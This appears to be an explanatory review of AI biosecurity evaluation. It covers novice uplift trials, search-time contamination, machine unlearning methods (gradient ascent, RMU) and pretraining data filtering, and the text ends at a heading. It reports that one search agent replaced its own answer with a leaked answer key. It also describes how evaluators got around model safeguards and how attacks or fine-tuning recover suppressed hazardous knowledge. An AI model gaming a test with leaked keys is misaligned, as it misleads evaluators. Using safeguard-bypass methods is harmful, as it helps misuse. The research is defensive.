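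Other measures were more favourable to the models. In the cell culture task, which involves keeping living cells healthy over several rounds of growth, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059). For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, people assigned to the model group were more likely to reach the step than people assigned to the internet group. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

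Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. Between the second and eighth weeks, people using models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

### Was the obstacle skill or bad advice?

One explanation for the weak result is that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and find hard to write down. If so, text from a model would be of limited use, whether it came from the model's weights or the web.

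*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) argues that the models' mistakes were also responsible. They and other researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, a research institute, re-examined the transcripts and notebooks from Hong and colleagues' trial. They concentrated on a step in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set before assembling them. Participants could do this entirely on a computer and already had all the sequences they needed.

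In the original analysis, 56 people in the model group had requested the correct pieces but only 12 completed the assembly task, which made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed, however, that many people had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, 27 people used the wrong pieces and another four used the wrong assembly method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked. Of those, 12 succeeded, or 41%, compared with 21% of the original 56.

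The 41% may be too high for everyone else, because people who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Even so, the reanalysis makes it hard to blame the result on tacit knowledge alone. It also supports part of the argument that public information isn't enough, because these participants had the information and still couldn't select what they needed, and the models often selected wrongly too.

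*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), adds that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills of very different difficulty. Its SecureBio authors estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that learning to diagnose a new kind of failure takes years. The cell culture result fits this view, since more than half of the novices with only the internet succeeded at a task experts had expected to be difficult. Success rates on the other tasks were much lower, so some obstacles remain, but the results don't show which kind of skill was missing.

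Based on the two trials, the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. That is plausible, but the trials also differed in how they measured performance. Zhang and colleagues mostly scored answers to individual questions, while Hong and colleagues required people to complete three long tasks. A small improvement at each step can be hard to see in a final success rate of 5%.

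Both trials used models from 2025, which are now well out of date. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and cope better with poorly written questions. This makes greater uplift likely, but better advice in a transcript may not lead to a better result in a laboratory. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described uplift studies with more advanced models as future work. Transformer reports that the AI Security Institute's internal studies had already found that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with AI help. By itself, this doesn't establish uplift, because some of Hong and colleagues' novices succeeded without AI help.

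### Which tests allow search?

Government and independent evaluators now run some tests with search to measure more than recall. For one test, UK AISI gave models web search and biology software and asked them to design plasmids, which are small rings of DNA used in genetic engineering. In the easy version, the testers supplied the database references for the DNA sequences. In the hard version, the model had to work out which sequences it needed and how to get them.

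Comparing the two versions helps show whether a model can find material itself or can only fetch what someone has already identified. Models learned to do both, but they still struggled to complete a design. For example, they joined sequences in the wrong order. Neither a closed-book test nor a test of search alone would have shown both the progress in finding sequences and the failure to combine them.

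In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) also tested agents that could browse the web. They were concerned that agents might let people with little training use specialised biology software. Many of the seven models scored around 80% when asked which program performs a given function, but all of them did worse when the question described a realistic project. In separate tests of running the software, giving the agents more biological detail didn't reliably improve their performance. These are useful measurements of what an agent can do, but the browsing scores don't show how well the same models would answer without web access.

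Testers also have to decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on. Lee and colleagues report that the leading hosted models often declined to answer questions involving high-risk biology or were blocked by a filter. A refusal is a relevant result in a test of the product, but it prevents testers from measuring what the weights hold. Hong and colleagues therefore used models without the usual safety filters, which makes their failure to find a clear uplift more informative.

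Counting on refusals when judging a hosted system would be risky. UK AISI found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, 89.6% of the participants using models gave no indication that safeguards had caused them difficulty. A tester who wants an upper limit on the danger should measure the system with search on and safeguards off, and then test separately how hard the safeguards are to bypass.

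### When the test is in the training data

All of these scores can be too high if the model has seen the test. Researchers call this contamination. It can happen during training, when test questions and answers are in the training data, or during the test, when a model with search finds them on the web.

A model trained on the test can give correct answers from memory without being able to handle similar questions. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which such models did worse on new tests of the same kind. One way to check for this is to write new questions of equal difficulty. If a model scores 85% on the published questions and 65% on the new ones, memorisation may account for much of the difference. Searching the training data for the test questions is more direct, but few developers publish their data.

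Memorised test answers are stored in the model's weights, so they can raise its score whether search is on or off. Keeping the questions private protects the test better than turning search off, and hazardous questions usually have to stay private anyway. UK AISI uses privately developed sets of more than 280 chemistry and 280 biology questions, and does not disclose the details of its high-risk tasks.

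### When the model finds the answers during the test

Contamination at search time affects only tests that allow search. Han and colleagues looked for it in three search agents from the company Perplexity. They gave the agents Humanity's Last Exam and two other public tests, then checked whether they had retrieved copies of the questions from Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets.

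On Humanity's Last Exam, each agent found copies of about 3.4% of the 2,500 questions with their answers. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer but switched to the copy's answer when the two differed. Agents found copies of about 1% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and 2–4% of those in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

The affected questions might have been easier, so the researchers blocked Hugging Face and asked the same questions again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. Since these questions made up 3.4% of Humanity's Last Exam, the drop would change the total score by at most about half a percentage point. Search contributed much more than that, roughly tripling the score of Perplexity's most thorough agent.

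Blocking a single website also misses copies on other sites. When Han and colleagues limited searches to pages dated before a test's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell, which suggests that later pages had helped. Some of those pages may have discussed the test questions, and others may just have been useful new sources.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider search, using six sets of medical questions, many of which also appear on exam-preparation sites and forums. It distinguishes between pages that contained both the question and its answer, pages that contained only the question or its background, and links that only pointed to the test. Only the pages with answers consistently helped the agents.

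The main experiments used Tongyi Deep Research, an agent from Alibaba. On MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions, the agent found a page with the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions. It had the right answer 19% of the time just before finding such a page and 79% just afterwards. The 19% figure is somewhat too low as a measure of its ability, because the researchers counted the agent as wrong whenever it had not yet given an answer.

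Wang and colleagues report that contamination raised scores by up to 4% on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This seems to be an overestimate. The agent scored 24.8% on the whole set and 20.8% on the questions for which its searches returned no suspicious links, but those questions may have been harder, so the 4-point difference doesn't establish the size of the effect. The researchers detected a leaked answer for only three of the 149 questions. Even if the agent would have got all three wrong without the leaks, its score would have fallen by only 2 points. The true effect could be larger, because their detector missed some leaks in another set of questions.

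The share of leaked questions is also a poor guide to how much a score is inflated. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical test. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so search added only 2 points, including any help from the leaked answers. The 97% may also be inflated, because MedQA is old and widely copied, and some of its questions may well have been in the model's training data.

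### What counts as cheating?

In a dangerous-capability test, a model can sometimes legitimately find the answer online. If a published paper explains how to solve a problem, a system that finds it has shown a real ability, and a person with bad intentions could use the paper too. An answer key is different because it exists only as a result of the test, so someone attempting a new task would have no key to find.

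The distinction is less clear when a test's questions come directly from published articles. Valyu, an agent that appears to search curated scientific sources, found no leaked answers to the 100 MedQA questions. But Wang and colleagues recorded a leak rate of 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from articles in the medical database PubMed. Finding the original article makes a question useless for testing reasoning, but it may be what the tester wants to measure if the test is whether a system can find dangerous information.

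Contamination can affect people as well as models. A few participants in Zhang and colleagues' trial found questions from two of the public tests online. The researchers asked them not to look at the answers and stopped collecting data early for Humanity's Last Exam, where the problem was worse. This was also the test on which novices with models beat the best model alone, so leaked answers might explain part of that result if anyone ignored the request.

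A fixed corpus, like the one Chen and colleagues built for BrowseComp-Plus, prevents models from finding answer keys. New questions, like those in LiveBrowseComp, help for a while. But a fixed corpus can't show what a hosted assistant would find on the live web. Testers who want to know that have to leave web access on, record every page the system opens, and recalculate the score without the questions whose answer keys it found. They also have to keep those records private because, as Han and colleagues warn, published search logs can leak answers too.

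## What does it show when a model is said to have unlearned something?

A developer may discover that a finished model has hazardous knowledge, or receive a request to delete someone's personal data. Training a new model without the relevant text can be extremely expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to change the existing model, which they call unlearning. Saying that a model has unlearned something could mean any of four things, and a test that supports one may not support the others.

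### Four claims

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) invented 200 authors to test unlearning on facts that no model had been trained on. One of these authors, Carmen Montenegro, writes historical fiction. Suppose a developer has trained a model on her biography and now wants it to forget her genre.

| Claim that is true | Situation | Claim that is still false |
|---|---|---|
| The model no longer says it | The model replies "I don't know", but its hidden states still favour the right genre | The weights no longer hold it |
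| The weights no longer hold it | The genre is gone, but the model writes gibberish whenever her name comes up | The model is as if never trained on her biography |
| The model is as if never trained on her biography | The developer retrained it without the biography, but a search tool finds the text online | The deployed system cannot produce it |
| The deployed system cannot produce it | A filter blocks every reply that mentions her, but the model still writes them | The model no longer says it |

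A model's failure to state a fact is weak evidence that the fact is gone from its weights, because a change near the end of the network can be enough to prevent an answer. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) divides a model into a backbone, which calculates the hidden states, and a decoder, which turns them into words. It shows mathematically that changing the decoder can make the output reveal almost nothing about a fact without removing any information from the hidden states, which depend only on the backbone.

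Erasing the genre also doesn't make the model what it would have been without the biography. A model never trained on text about Montenegro would probably guess a genre in a fluent sentence, so gibberish suggests that someone has tampered with this topic. The biography may have taught the model other things too, and erasing one fact doesn't remove them.

Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, give the usual formal definition of "as if never trained". Training involves chance, so the definition compares the models that two procedures might produce. Let M be the result of unlearning and A the result of retraining without the documents. For every set T of possible models, the definition requires

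e^(−ε) × (Pr[A in T] − δ) ≤ Pr[M in T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A in T] + δ

The parameters ε and δ set how much unlearning may differ from retraining, and when both are zero, the two procedures are equivalent. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, if retraining produces a certain kind of model 20% of the time, unlearning must produce it between 17% and 23% of the time. The definition applies to a procedure, so examining a single model cannot confirm that the definition is met.

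Even procedures that meet the definition with small values of ε and δ can leave detectable traces. Hsu and colleagues tested image classifiers that were supposed to have forgotten certain pictures. For more than 7% of those pictures, the unlearned classifier recognised slightly altered copies better than a retrained one did. The percentage does not apply to language models, which rarely come with such a guarantee.

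### Removing data and preventing outputs

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that unlearning research has combined two different aims. Removal eliminates the effect of particular training data on the weights, while suppression prevents certain outputs.

A developer can delete a document from a training set, but the weights contain no separate item that corresponds to it, so strictly removing it means retraining the model without the document. Researchers often call such retraining the "gold standard" of unlearning. Most methods for language models instead try to suppress the information, either by changing the model or by filtering its inputs or outputs.

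Suppressing information in a model's outputs is no substitute for removing the data, since the data's effect on the weights may remain. Bogen and colleagues also argue that removal doesn't guarantee suppression, because a retrained model can infer what a missing document said from the remaining documents. In one of their examples, a developer deletes a person's records and retrains the model, but the training data still includes similar people. If a user then supplies the person's address and demographic details in the prompt, the model may correctly infer the person's state of health.

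Their clearest example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. The training set contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it included personal photographs from places such as Disney World. When asked for Mickey Mouse, the model produced a recognisable one. The language models that identified Paris from its distances to other cities are a similar case.

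Another of their examples is weaker. They point out that a model could generate a deleted phone number from what it has learned about phone numbers in general. But if no other document contains the number, the model could only produce it by a lucky guess, and a user would have no reason to believe it.

A developer who removes data to prevent inference has to decide how much else to remove. Bogen and colleagues discuss a developer who wants an image model to forget Spiderman. Deleting the copyrighted pictures leaves photographs of people dressed as Spiderman for Halloween. Deleting everything about spiders, comic books and the colours red and blue might work, but it would remove far more than the developer intended.

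*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) proposes a more selective method for unlearning facts. Suppose a model should forget that Montenegro lives in Seville, but also knows that she teaches at a certain school and that the school is in Seville. The method maps the routes by which the model could work out the unwanted fact, then finds a minimum cut, the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every route. Here, the model could forget either where she teaches or where the school is. The paper reports much deeper forgetting than when only the target fact is unlearned. The method's success depends on finding all the routes, and each cut removes a fact that nobody asked to delete.

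A filter that blocks pictures of Spider-Man has to recognise him, so the system as a whole still contains information about him even if the image model does not.

### Gradient ascent

*K-Bench* (2026), a test of unlearning in AI agents, divides the methods into those that change the weights and those that act only while the model runs, for example by altering its input or activations. The second kind leaves the weights unchanged, so it cannot show that knowledge has been removed from them.

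The simplest way to change the weights is gradient ascent, which is training in reverse. In TOFU, it works like this:

1. The researchers collect a forget set, the questions and answers that the model should no longer know.
2. They calculate the model's loss on each answer, and the gradient of that loss.
3. They move the weights a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and repeat.

As a formula, with η for the size of the step:

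new weights = old weights + η × ∇L(forget set)

Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the ordinary training update, so it raises the loss instead of lowering it. If the model gives the correct word a probability of 90%, the loss is about 0.1. If gradient ascent lowers that probability to 1%, the loss rises to about 4.6.

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point because the loss has no upper limit. It also pushes harder on a word as the model forgets it, because the gradient of the standard loss includes the factor 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of the correct word. The same factor makes ordinary training slow down as the model learns. Gradient ascent also damages the model's other answers, since they depend on the same weights.

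Gradient difference tries to limit this damage by also training the model normally on a retain set, the material it should keep. It minimises

−L(forget set) + L(retain set)

Maini and colleagues also tried a variant that keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original ones. After two passes through the forget set, one model answered a question about an author's plans with "With a successful Marais Marauders series behind running running running". Another method trains the model to reply that it doesn't know. These replies are more readable, but the method is designed only to change what the model says.

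### Steering a topic towards noise

RMU, short for "representation misdirection for unlearning", changes hidden states instead of answers. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, developed it to remove whole areas of hazardous knowledge. The procedure is:

1. Choose one layer of the network and a random direction **u**, which stays the same throughout.
2. Feed the model hazardous text, such as certain biology papers, and adjust the weights so that the hidden state at that layer moves towards *c* × **u**, where *c* is a chosen size.
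3. Feed it ordinary text from Wikipedia and adjust the weights so that the hidden state stays close to that of the original model.
4. Alternate between the two kinds of text until the model handles both as intended.

The loss that RMU minimises has one term for each kind of text:

L = average of ‖h_new − *c***u**‖² over hazardous tokens + α × average of ‖h_new − h_old‖² over ordinary tokens

Here h is the hidden state at the chosen layer, the double bars denote distance, and α sets the weight on preserving ordinary knowledge. After RMU, a hazardous question produces a large, meaningless hidden state that the later layers can't process.

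To save memory, Li and colleagues updated only the chosen layer and the two before it. The later layers keep their original weights, so any knowledge stored there remains, although those layers no longer receive the input they need to use it. Simple classifiers trained to predict the right answers from the hidden states did only slightly better than chance. That is good evidence that the information does not reach the hidden states on hazardous questions, but it can't show that the unchanged weights have lost it.

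*bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that doing better may take a lot of compute. Training spreads what people think of as one capability across the weights in whatever way helps prediction. Removing it would mean reorganising much of the network, so most methods only suppress the behaviour. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but it fits the finding that individual attention heads do not specialise cleanly in memory or context.

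### What TOFU and WMDP compare

TOFU compares an unlearned model with one that never learned the facts. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on all the questions and answers, and another copy, the reference, on all except those about the authors to be forgotten. They then applied unlearning to the first copy and checked whether it behaved like the reference.

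For each question, they calculated a truth ratio:

truth ratio = average probability of five wrong answers / probability of a correct answer

The probabilities are adjusted for length, and the correct answer is a paraphrase, so that the model gets no credit for memorising the exact wording. For Montenegro, a wrong answer might be "romance". In a made-up example, a model that knows her genre gives wrong answers an average probability of 0.05 and the correct one 0.50, for a ratio of 0.1. The reference, which can only guess, gives both 0.20, for a ratio of 1. If gradient ascent has gone too far, the ratio might be 10, because the model now avoids the correct answer. Such a model hasn't forgotten the genre in any useful sense, since anyone could find it by looking for the answer the model avoids.

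A statistical test then compares the unlearned model's ratios with those of the reference. A low p-value means the two models are clearly different. When Maini and colleagues tried to remove two authors, none of their four methods reached a p-value of 0.05. With 10 or 20 authors, some models passed, but they had become nearly useless. Later methods have done better. A high p-value is still fairly weak evidence of unlearning, since it shows only that one test on one set of questions found no difference.

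WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has no such reference model. It consists of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, 3,668 of them in the published version of *The WMDP Benchmark*. The questions cover knowledge close to hazardous information without including the most sensitive details. Researchers compare a model's score before and after unlearning and check that its general knowledge survives, usually with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Both tests have four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. Li and colleagues reported these results for RMU:

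| Model | Hazardous biology, before | After | MMLU, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7% | 31.2% | 58.1% | 57.1% |
| Yi 34B | 75.3% | 30.7% | 72.6% | 70.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8% | 34.0% | 68.2% | 67.1% |

These are large drops with little apparent harm to general performance. But a model that had never read the hazardous papers would still know general biology and could probably rule out some wrong options, so it should score somewhat above chance, which is 25%. A score near 25% may mean that unlearning has damaged related knowledge too, and the researchers found that Zephyr had lost knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. The MMLU average hardly shows this because few of its questions are on those subjects.

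### Collateral damage and hidden retention

In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) extended WMDP into WMDP++ to test for both problems. WMDP++ adds 100 harmless questions in biology and 100 in cybersecurity on topics close to the hazardous ones. It also records the highest score that any of several attacks recovers on the hazardous questions. They applied five unlearning methods to two open models. The table shows some of the biology results.

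| Model and method | Hazardous questions | Hazardous questions, best attack | MMLU | Harmless questions nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 69.1% | – | 60.1% | 100% |
| with RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 40.2% | 26% |
| with SimNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 37.1% | 29% |
| with OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 62.5% | 53.8% | 38% |
| Zephyr 7B, original | 65.9% | – | 58.7% | 98% |
| with RMU | 31.7% | 36.4% | 57.6% | 47% |
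| with ELM | 26.6% | 54.1% | 52.8% | 28% |

RMU and SimNPO look almost equally good on Llama in the ordinary test. But attacks recovered 79% of the accuracy that SimNPO had removed, and 7% of what RMU had removed. SimNPO had evidently suppressed most of the knowledge without erasing it.

The low recovery from RMU is harder to interpret. On Llama, RMU also cut the MMLU score by 20 points and left the model guessing on the harmless questions. In the cybersecurity version, the model's MMLU score fell to 23%, no better than chance. An attack can't recover much from a model that has stopped answering multiple-choice questions properly, even if the knowledge is still in its weights. Zephyr is a better test because RMU left its general knowledge nearly intact. The attacks recovered little there too, but other attacks might recover more.

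Collateral damage was severe in nearly every case. Zephyr with RMU lost about one point on MMLU but 51 points on the harmless biology questions. GPT-5.2 wrote those questions, and only language models checked the biology ones, so some may be flawed. The original models' near-perfect scores suggest that the questions were easier than the PhD level the researchers had asked for, which makes the unlearned models' failures more striking.

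### Measuring what is left inside

Attacks take effort, so Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, looked for an internal measurement that could predict whether knowledge would come back. Their measure, J-Access, uses questions that point to a forgotten author without giving the name. It converts the hidden states in the middle and later layers into lists of likely words and checks whether part of the name appears in the top ten. It counts only questions for which the model doesn't write the name in its answer. If A is the share of questions on which the name appears internally, then

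J-Access = (A for the unlearned model − A for the reference) / (A for the original model − A for the reference)

A score of 1 means the name is as accessible as before unlearning, and 0 means it is no more accessible than in a reference model that never trained on the author. The researchers measured 398 publicly available models that had undergone unlearning on TOFU with eight different methods. In 85% of them, the name was more accessible than in the reference model. The median score was 0.69, so the typical model had closed less than a third of the gap. The median was 0 for one method and 1 for another.

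Song and colleagues then trained some of these models a little further, on data that left out the facts to be tested. If a forgotten fact came back, it had probably still been in the weights. They gave the reference model the same training to account for anything a model could newly learn or guess. Models with higher J-Access scores recovered faster, with a rank correlation of −0.70 between the score and the number of training steps needed. The score's correlation with how much they recovered was weaker, at 0.35, and only 0.18 among models that had passed the ordinary forgetting test, which are the ones for which a developer would most want a forecast.

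J-Access couldn't predict which individual facts would return. It scored 0.504, where guessing scores 0.5. A developer could use it to compare versions of a model, but not to assure a particular person that the model has forgotten them.

J-Access also stopped being informative when the researchers trained a model to lower it. With the strongest penalty, J-Access fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that came back after further training rose from 28.3% to 38.7%. The penalty had hidden the names from the measurement. Some unlearning seems to go deeper. When a separate internal test found deep deletion, almost nothing came back (0–2.5% of facts), compared with 70–80% in models where it found shallow deletion. All of these facts were about invented authors and entered the models through fine-tuning, so facts that appear many times in pre-training data may be harder to delete.

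### Asking in another language

Changing the language of a question can also change the result of an unlearning test. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) used a translated version of TOFU to unlearn facts in one language and test for them in others. The table gives p-values for Llama 3 8B, and Lizzo and Heck count values above 0.1 as successful forgetting.

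| Language of the questions | After unlearning in English | After unlearning in Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.257 | 0.002 |
| Spanish | 0.197 | 0.00004 |
| Italian | 0.249 | 0.0000009 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.174 | 0.090 |
| Hindi in its own script | 0.040 | 0.154 |

A developer who tested the model only in English would report success, although it fails in Hindi script. That failure is narrow and would count as a pass with a cut-off of 0.01. After unlearning in Hindi, the model failed much more clearly in English, Spanish and Italian.

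A low p-value shows that the model differs from the reference, not that it gave the right answer. Some of the difference may come from general damage, because the model's overall performance in Hindi fell by almost a third after unlearning in English. The study also used only one unlearning method. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) has more direct evidence that the facts survive. Adjusting an unlearned model's hidden states restored more than half of the lost performance in English and part of it in other languages, even though the adjustment contained none of the forgotten facts.

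Lizzo and Heck recommend testing unlearning at three levels: with the original questions, with paraphrases and translations, and with deliberate attempts to recover the information. They accept that passing even the third level doesn't guarantee that the information is gone.

### When is suppression enough?

Defenders of unlearning can reply that most people use a model only through a company's service, so what the weights contain may not matter if no prompt can make the model output it. Llama 3.1 70B appears to store passages of *The Da Vinci Code* that it would almost never output, so their presence makes little practical difference to someone who can only send prompts. Li and colleagues designed RMU for this situation, and they propose that a company give the public the unlearned model and approved researchers the original.

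The WMDP++ results partly support this reply. For Llama 3 8B in biology, all five unlearned models scored 26% or below under two kinds of prompt-based attack, while an attack that needed the weights raised scores to as high as 62.5%. But prompts alone raised one version of Zephyr from 26.6% to 54.1%, so keeping the weights private does not make every unlearning method safe. A determined user could also try other kinds of prompt.

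The reply holds only if the company keeps the weights secret and prevents customers from undoing the change through any further training it offers. Li and colleagues suggest applying unlearning again after a customer's fine-tuning, before the model goes back into service. The suppression must also withstand persistent prompting in every language the service accepts. If the service can search the web, the company must also control what the search returns, because the model can use a fetched document to answer questions it no longer answers from memory.

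The reply fails when a developer publishes the weights or someone steals them. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, ranks unlearning methods by the kind of access they can withstand. It puts most gradient-based methods at the lowest level, where the knowledge may persist in the weights. Only true deletion would hold against someone with full access to the model, and the survey calls such deletion an open problem for large language models. One alternative is to keep hazardous text out of the training data.

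Suppression is also not enough when the aim is removal itself, such as when a law requires a developer to erase someone's data. Bogen and colleagues say suppression might satisfy some legal requirements but not others, depending on the wording of the law and on how unusual a prompt must be to expose the information.

If the aim is only to prevent harmful answers from a hosted service, unlearning should be compared with the service's existing refusals and filters, which UK AISI's tests suggest people can bypass. Once someone has bypassed the refusals, a model that produces gibberish about a hazardous topic is safer than one that answers correctly, even if its weights still hold the knowledge. But the same change can also make the model give worse answers to legitimate questions, such as a student's question about basic virology.

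## Can knowledge be kept out of the weights, or stored where it can be deleted?

Unlearning starts with a model that has already learned the unwanted material. A developer who plans ahead can instead filter that material out of the training data, or keep it in a separate part of the system, such as a searchable store or a detachable set of weights, and delete that part if necessary.

### Filtering out hazardous biology

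In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch with and without text related to biological threats. The models differed only in their training data. Each had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of higher-quality and more specialised text.

The full filter has two stages:

1. A blocklist searches every document for about 6,000 terms that a language model had picked out of 24,453 papers on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data. More than 90% of documents pass at this point.
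2. A small language model, trained on examples labelled by experts, reads each remaining document and estimates the probability that it is hazardous. It should keep advice to cover your cough, even though the advice mentions pathogens, and remove instructions for making one.

Building and running this filter took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model. The researchers also tried a "strong" filter, which skipped the second stage and removed every document the blocklist flagged. It removed 8.4% of the documents from the web text and 9.4% from the specialised text. The "weak" filter treated the web text the same way but used both stages on the specialised text, removing 5.0% of those documents.

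They measured hazardous knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on these questions, so they dropped the ones that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that presented each answer to the model separately and counted the one to which the model assigned the highest probability as its choice. Guessing scores 25% in both versions.

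| Training data | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, answers scored separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |

*Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, which led the study, describes the filtered models' scores as close to random chance. That is true when the answers are scored separately, but in the multiple-choice version the weak filter removed only half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. The remaining advantage may reflect general rather than hazardous knowledge of biology.

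Filtering had little effect on general performance. The small differences in the last column probably aren't meaningful, since the weak filter's higher average comes mostly from a seven-point gain on a test of predicting a passage's last word, which has no obvious connection to biology. Even the unfiltered model knew fairly little about the hazardous topic, so the experiment can't show how well filtering would work for a much larger model.

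### Putting the knowledge back

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, so O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on up to 300 million tokens from the papers that the test questions came from. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered model. The researchers also tested circuit breaking, a method applied after training that, like RMU, scrambles a model's hidden states when a hazardous topic comes up. A little of the same fine-tuning removed its protection, and even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly did so. The Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores.

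This fits the idea that circuit breaking hides knowledge, while filtering prevents a model from learning most of it. A small change to the weights can restore hidden knowledge, but the model has to learn missing knowledge from new text.

Still, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of what the models had trained on, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to do this much fine-tuning could probably do more. They argue that good data would be harder to get than computing power, and note that WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make. But that figure includes writing the test questions, so it overstates the cost of collecting papers. An attacker could also run a similar filter on public web text and keep what it removes. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on 80,000 of the removed documents, its score rose less than with the same amount of text from the papers, but they expect that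 fine-tuning on all the removed documents would work better.

### Filtered models can still read

The experiment in the study most relevant to where knowledge is stored is an open-book test. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of hazardous-biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial for one who had it.

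The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the right abstract was in the context. The filter removed facts about biological threats, but not the ability to read English and find an answer in a paragraph, which a model learns from almost any text.

Filtering can therefore support the claim that a model's weights lack certain knowledge, but not the claim that a system built on the model can't supply it. EleutherAI compares the open-book test to retrieval-augmented generation with perfect retrieval. A real search agent would have to find the paper first, which may be harder for a model that knows little about the subject. EleutherAI did not test this, or whether a filtered model could combine many papers into a long procedure.

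Combining filtering with circuit breaking made the models fail even when the abstract contained the answer. But no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and an abstract together, and someone who has downloaded the weights can use both.

EleutherAI suggests that a company running its own model could apply the same result by storing hazardous knowledge in a database that the model can search only when working for a trusted user, such as a vaccine researcher. The company would then control who can access the documents, rather than rely on the model to refuse everyone else.

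### Training against a topic

A filter misses some documents, and a model can also learn about a topic from indirect mentions or infer facts that no document states. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tries to counter this by taking one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary training steps. The ordinary steps can repair much of the damage that gradient ascent does to the model's other abilities.

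They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous topic. They ranked educational web pages by medical content, removed the most medical pages, which made up 20% of all tokens, and used the top quarter of the removed text for gradient ascent. Then they fine-tuned each model on medical articles from PubMed and counted the fine-tuning tokens it needed before it could predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model did. The table gives these counts in millions. Token filtering removes individual medical words and phrases instead of whole pages. The RMU column gives the results for the filtered model with RMU applied after training.

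| Weights | Page filtering | Token filtering | Page filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, DETER needed about 20 times as much fine-tuning as page filtering alone. It barely affected how well the model predicted ordinary text, but it harmed the model's knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine, somewhat more than page filtering did.

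Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 1.5 million words, or 0.01% of what the model had trained on, and Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that these budgets are small. The figures for page filtering also look very different from O'Brien and colleagues' result, in which filtered models were still behind after 300 million tokens. Much of the difference probably comes from what each study measured. Predicting PubMed articles depends partly on their style and vocabulary, which a model can pick up quickly, whereas answering questions about hazardous biology requires particular facts.

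When Glarou and Jaggi continued the fine-tuning and tested the models on medical questions, DETER kept its advantage over page filtering, but token filtering matched it by the end. The result is promising for small models and one harmless topic. Nobody has yet shown that it holds for hazardous knowledge or for models as large as those companies release.

### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

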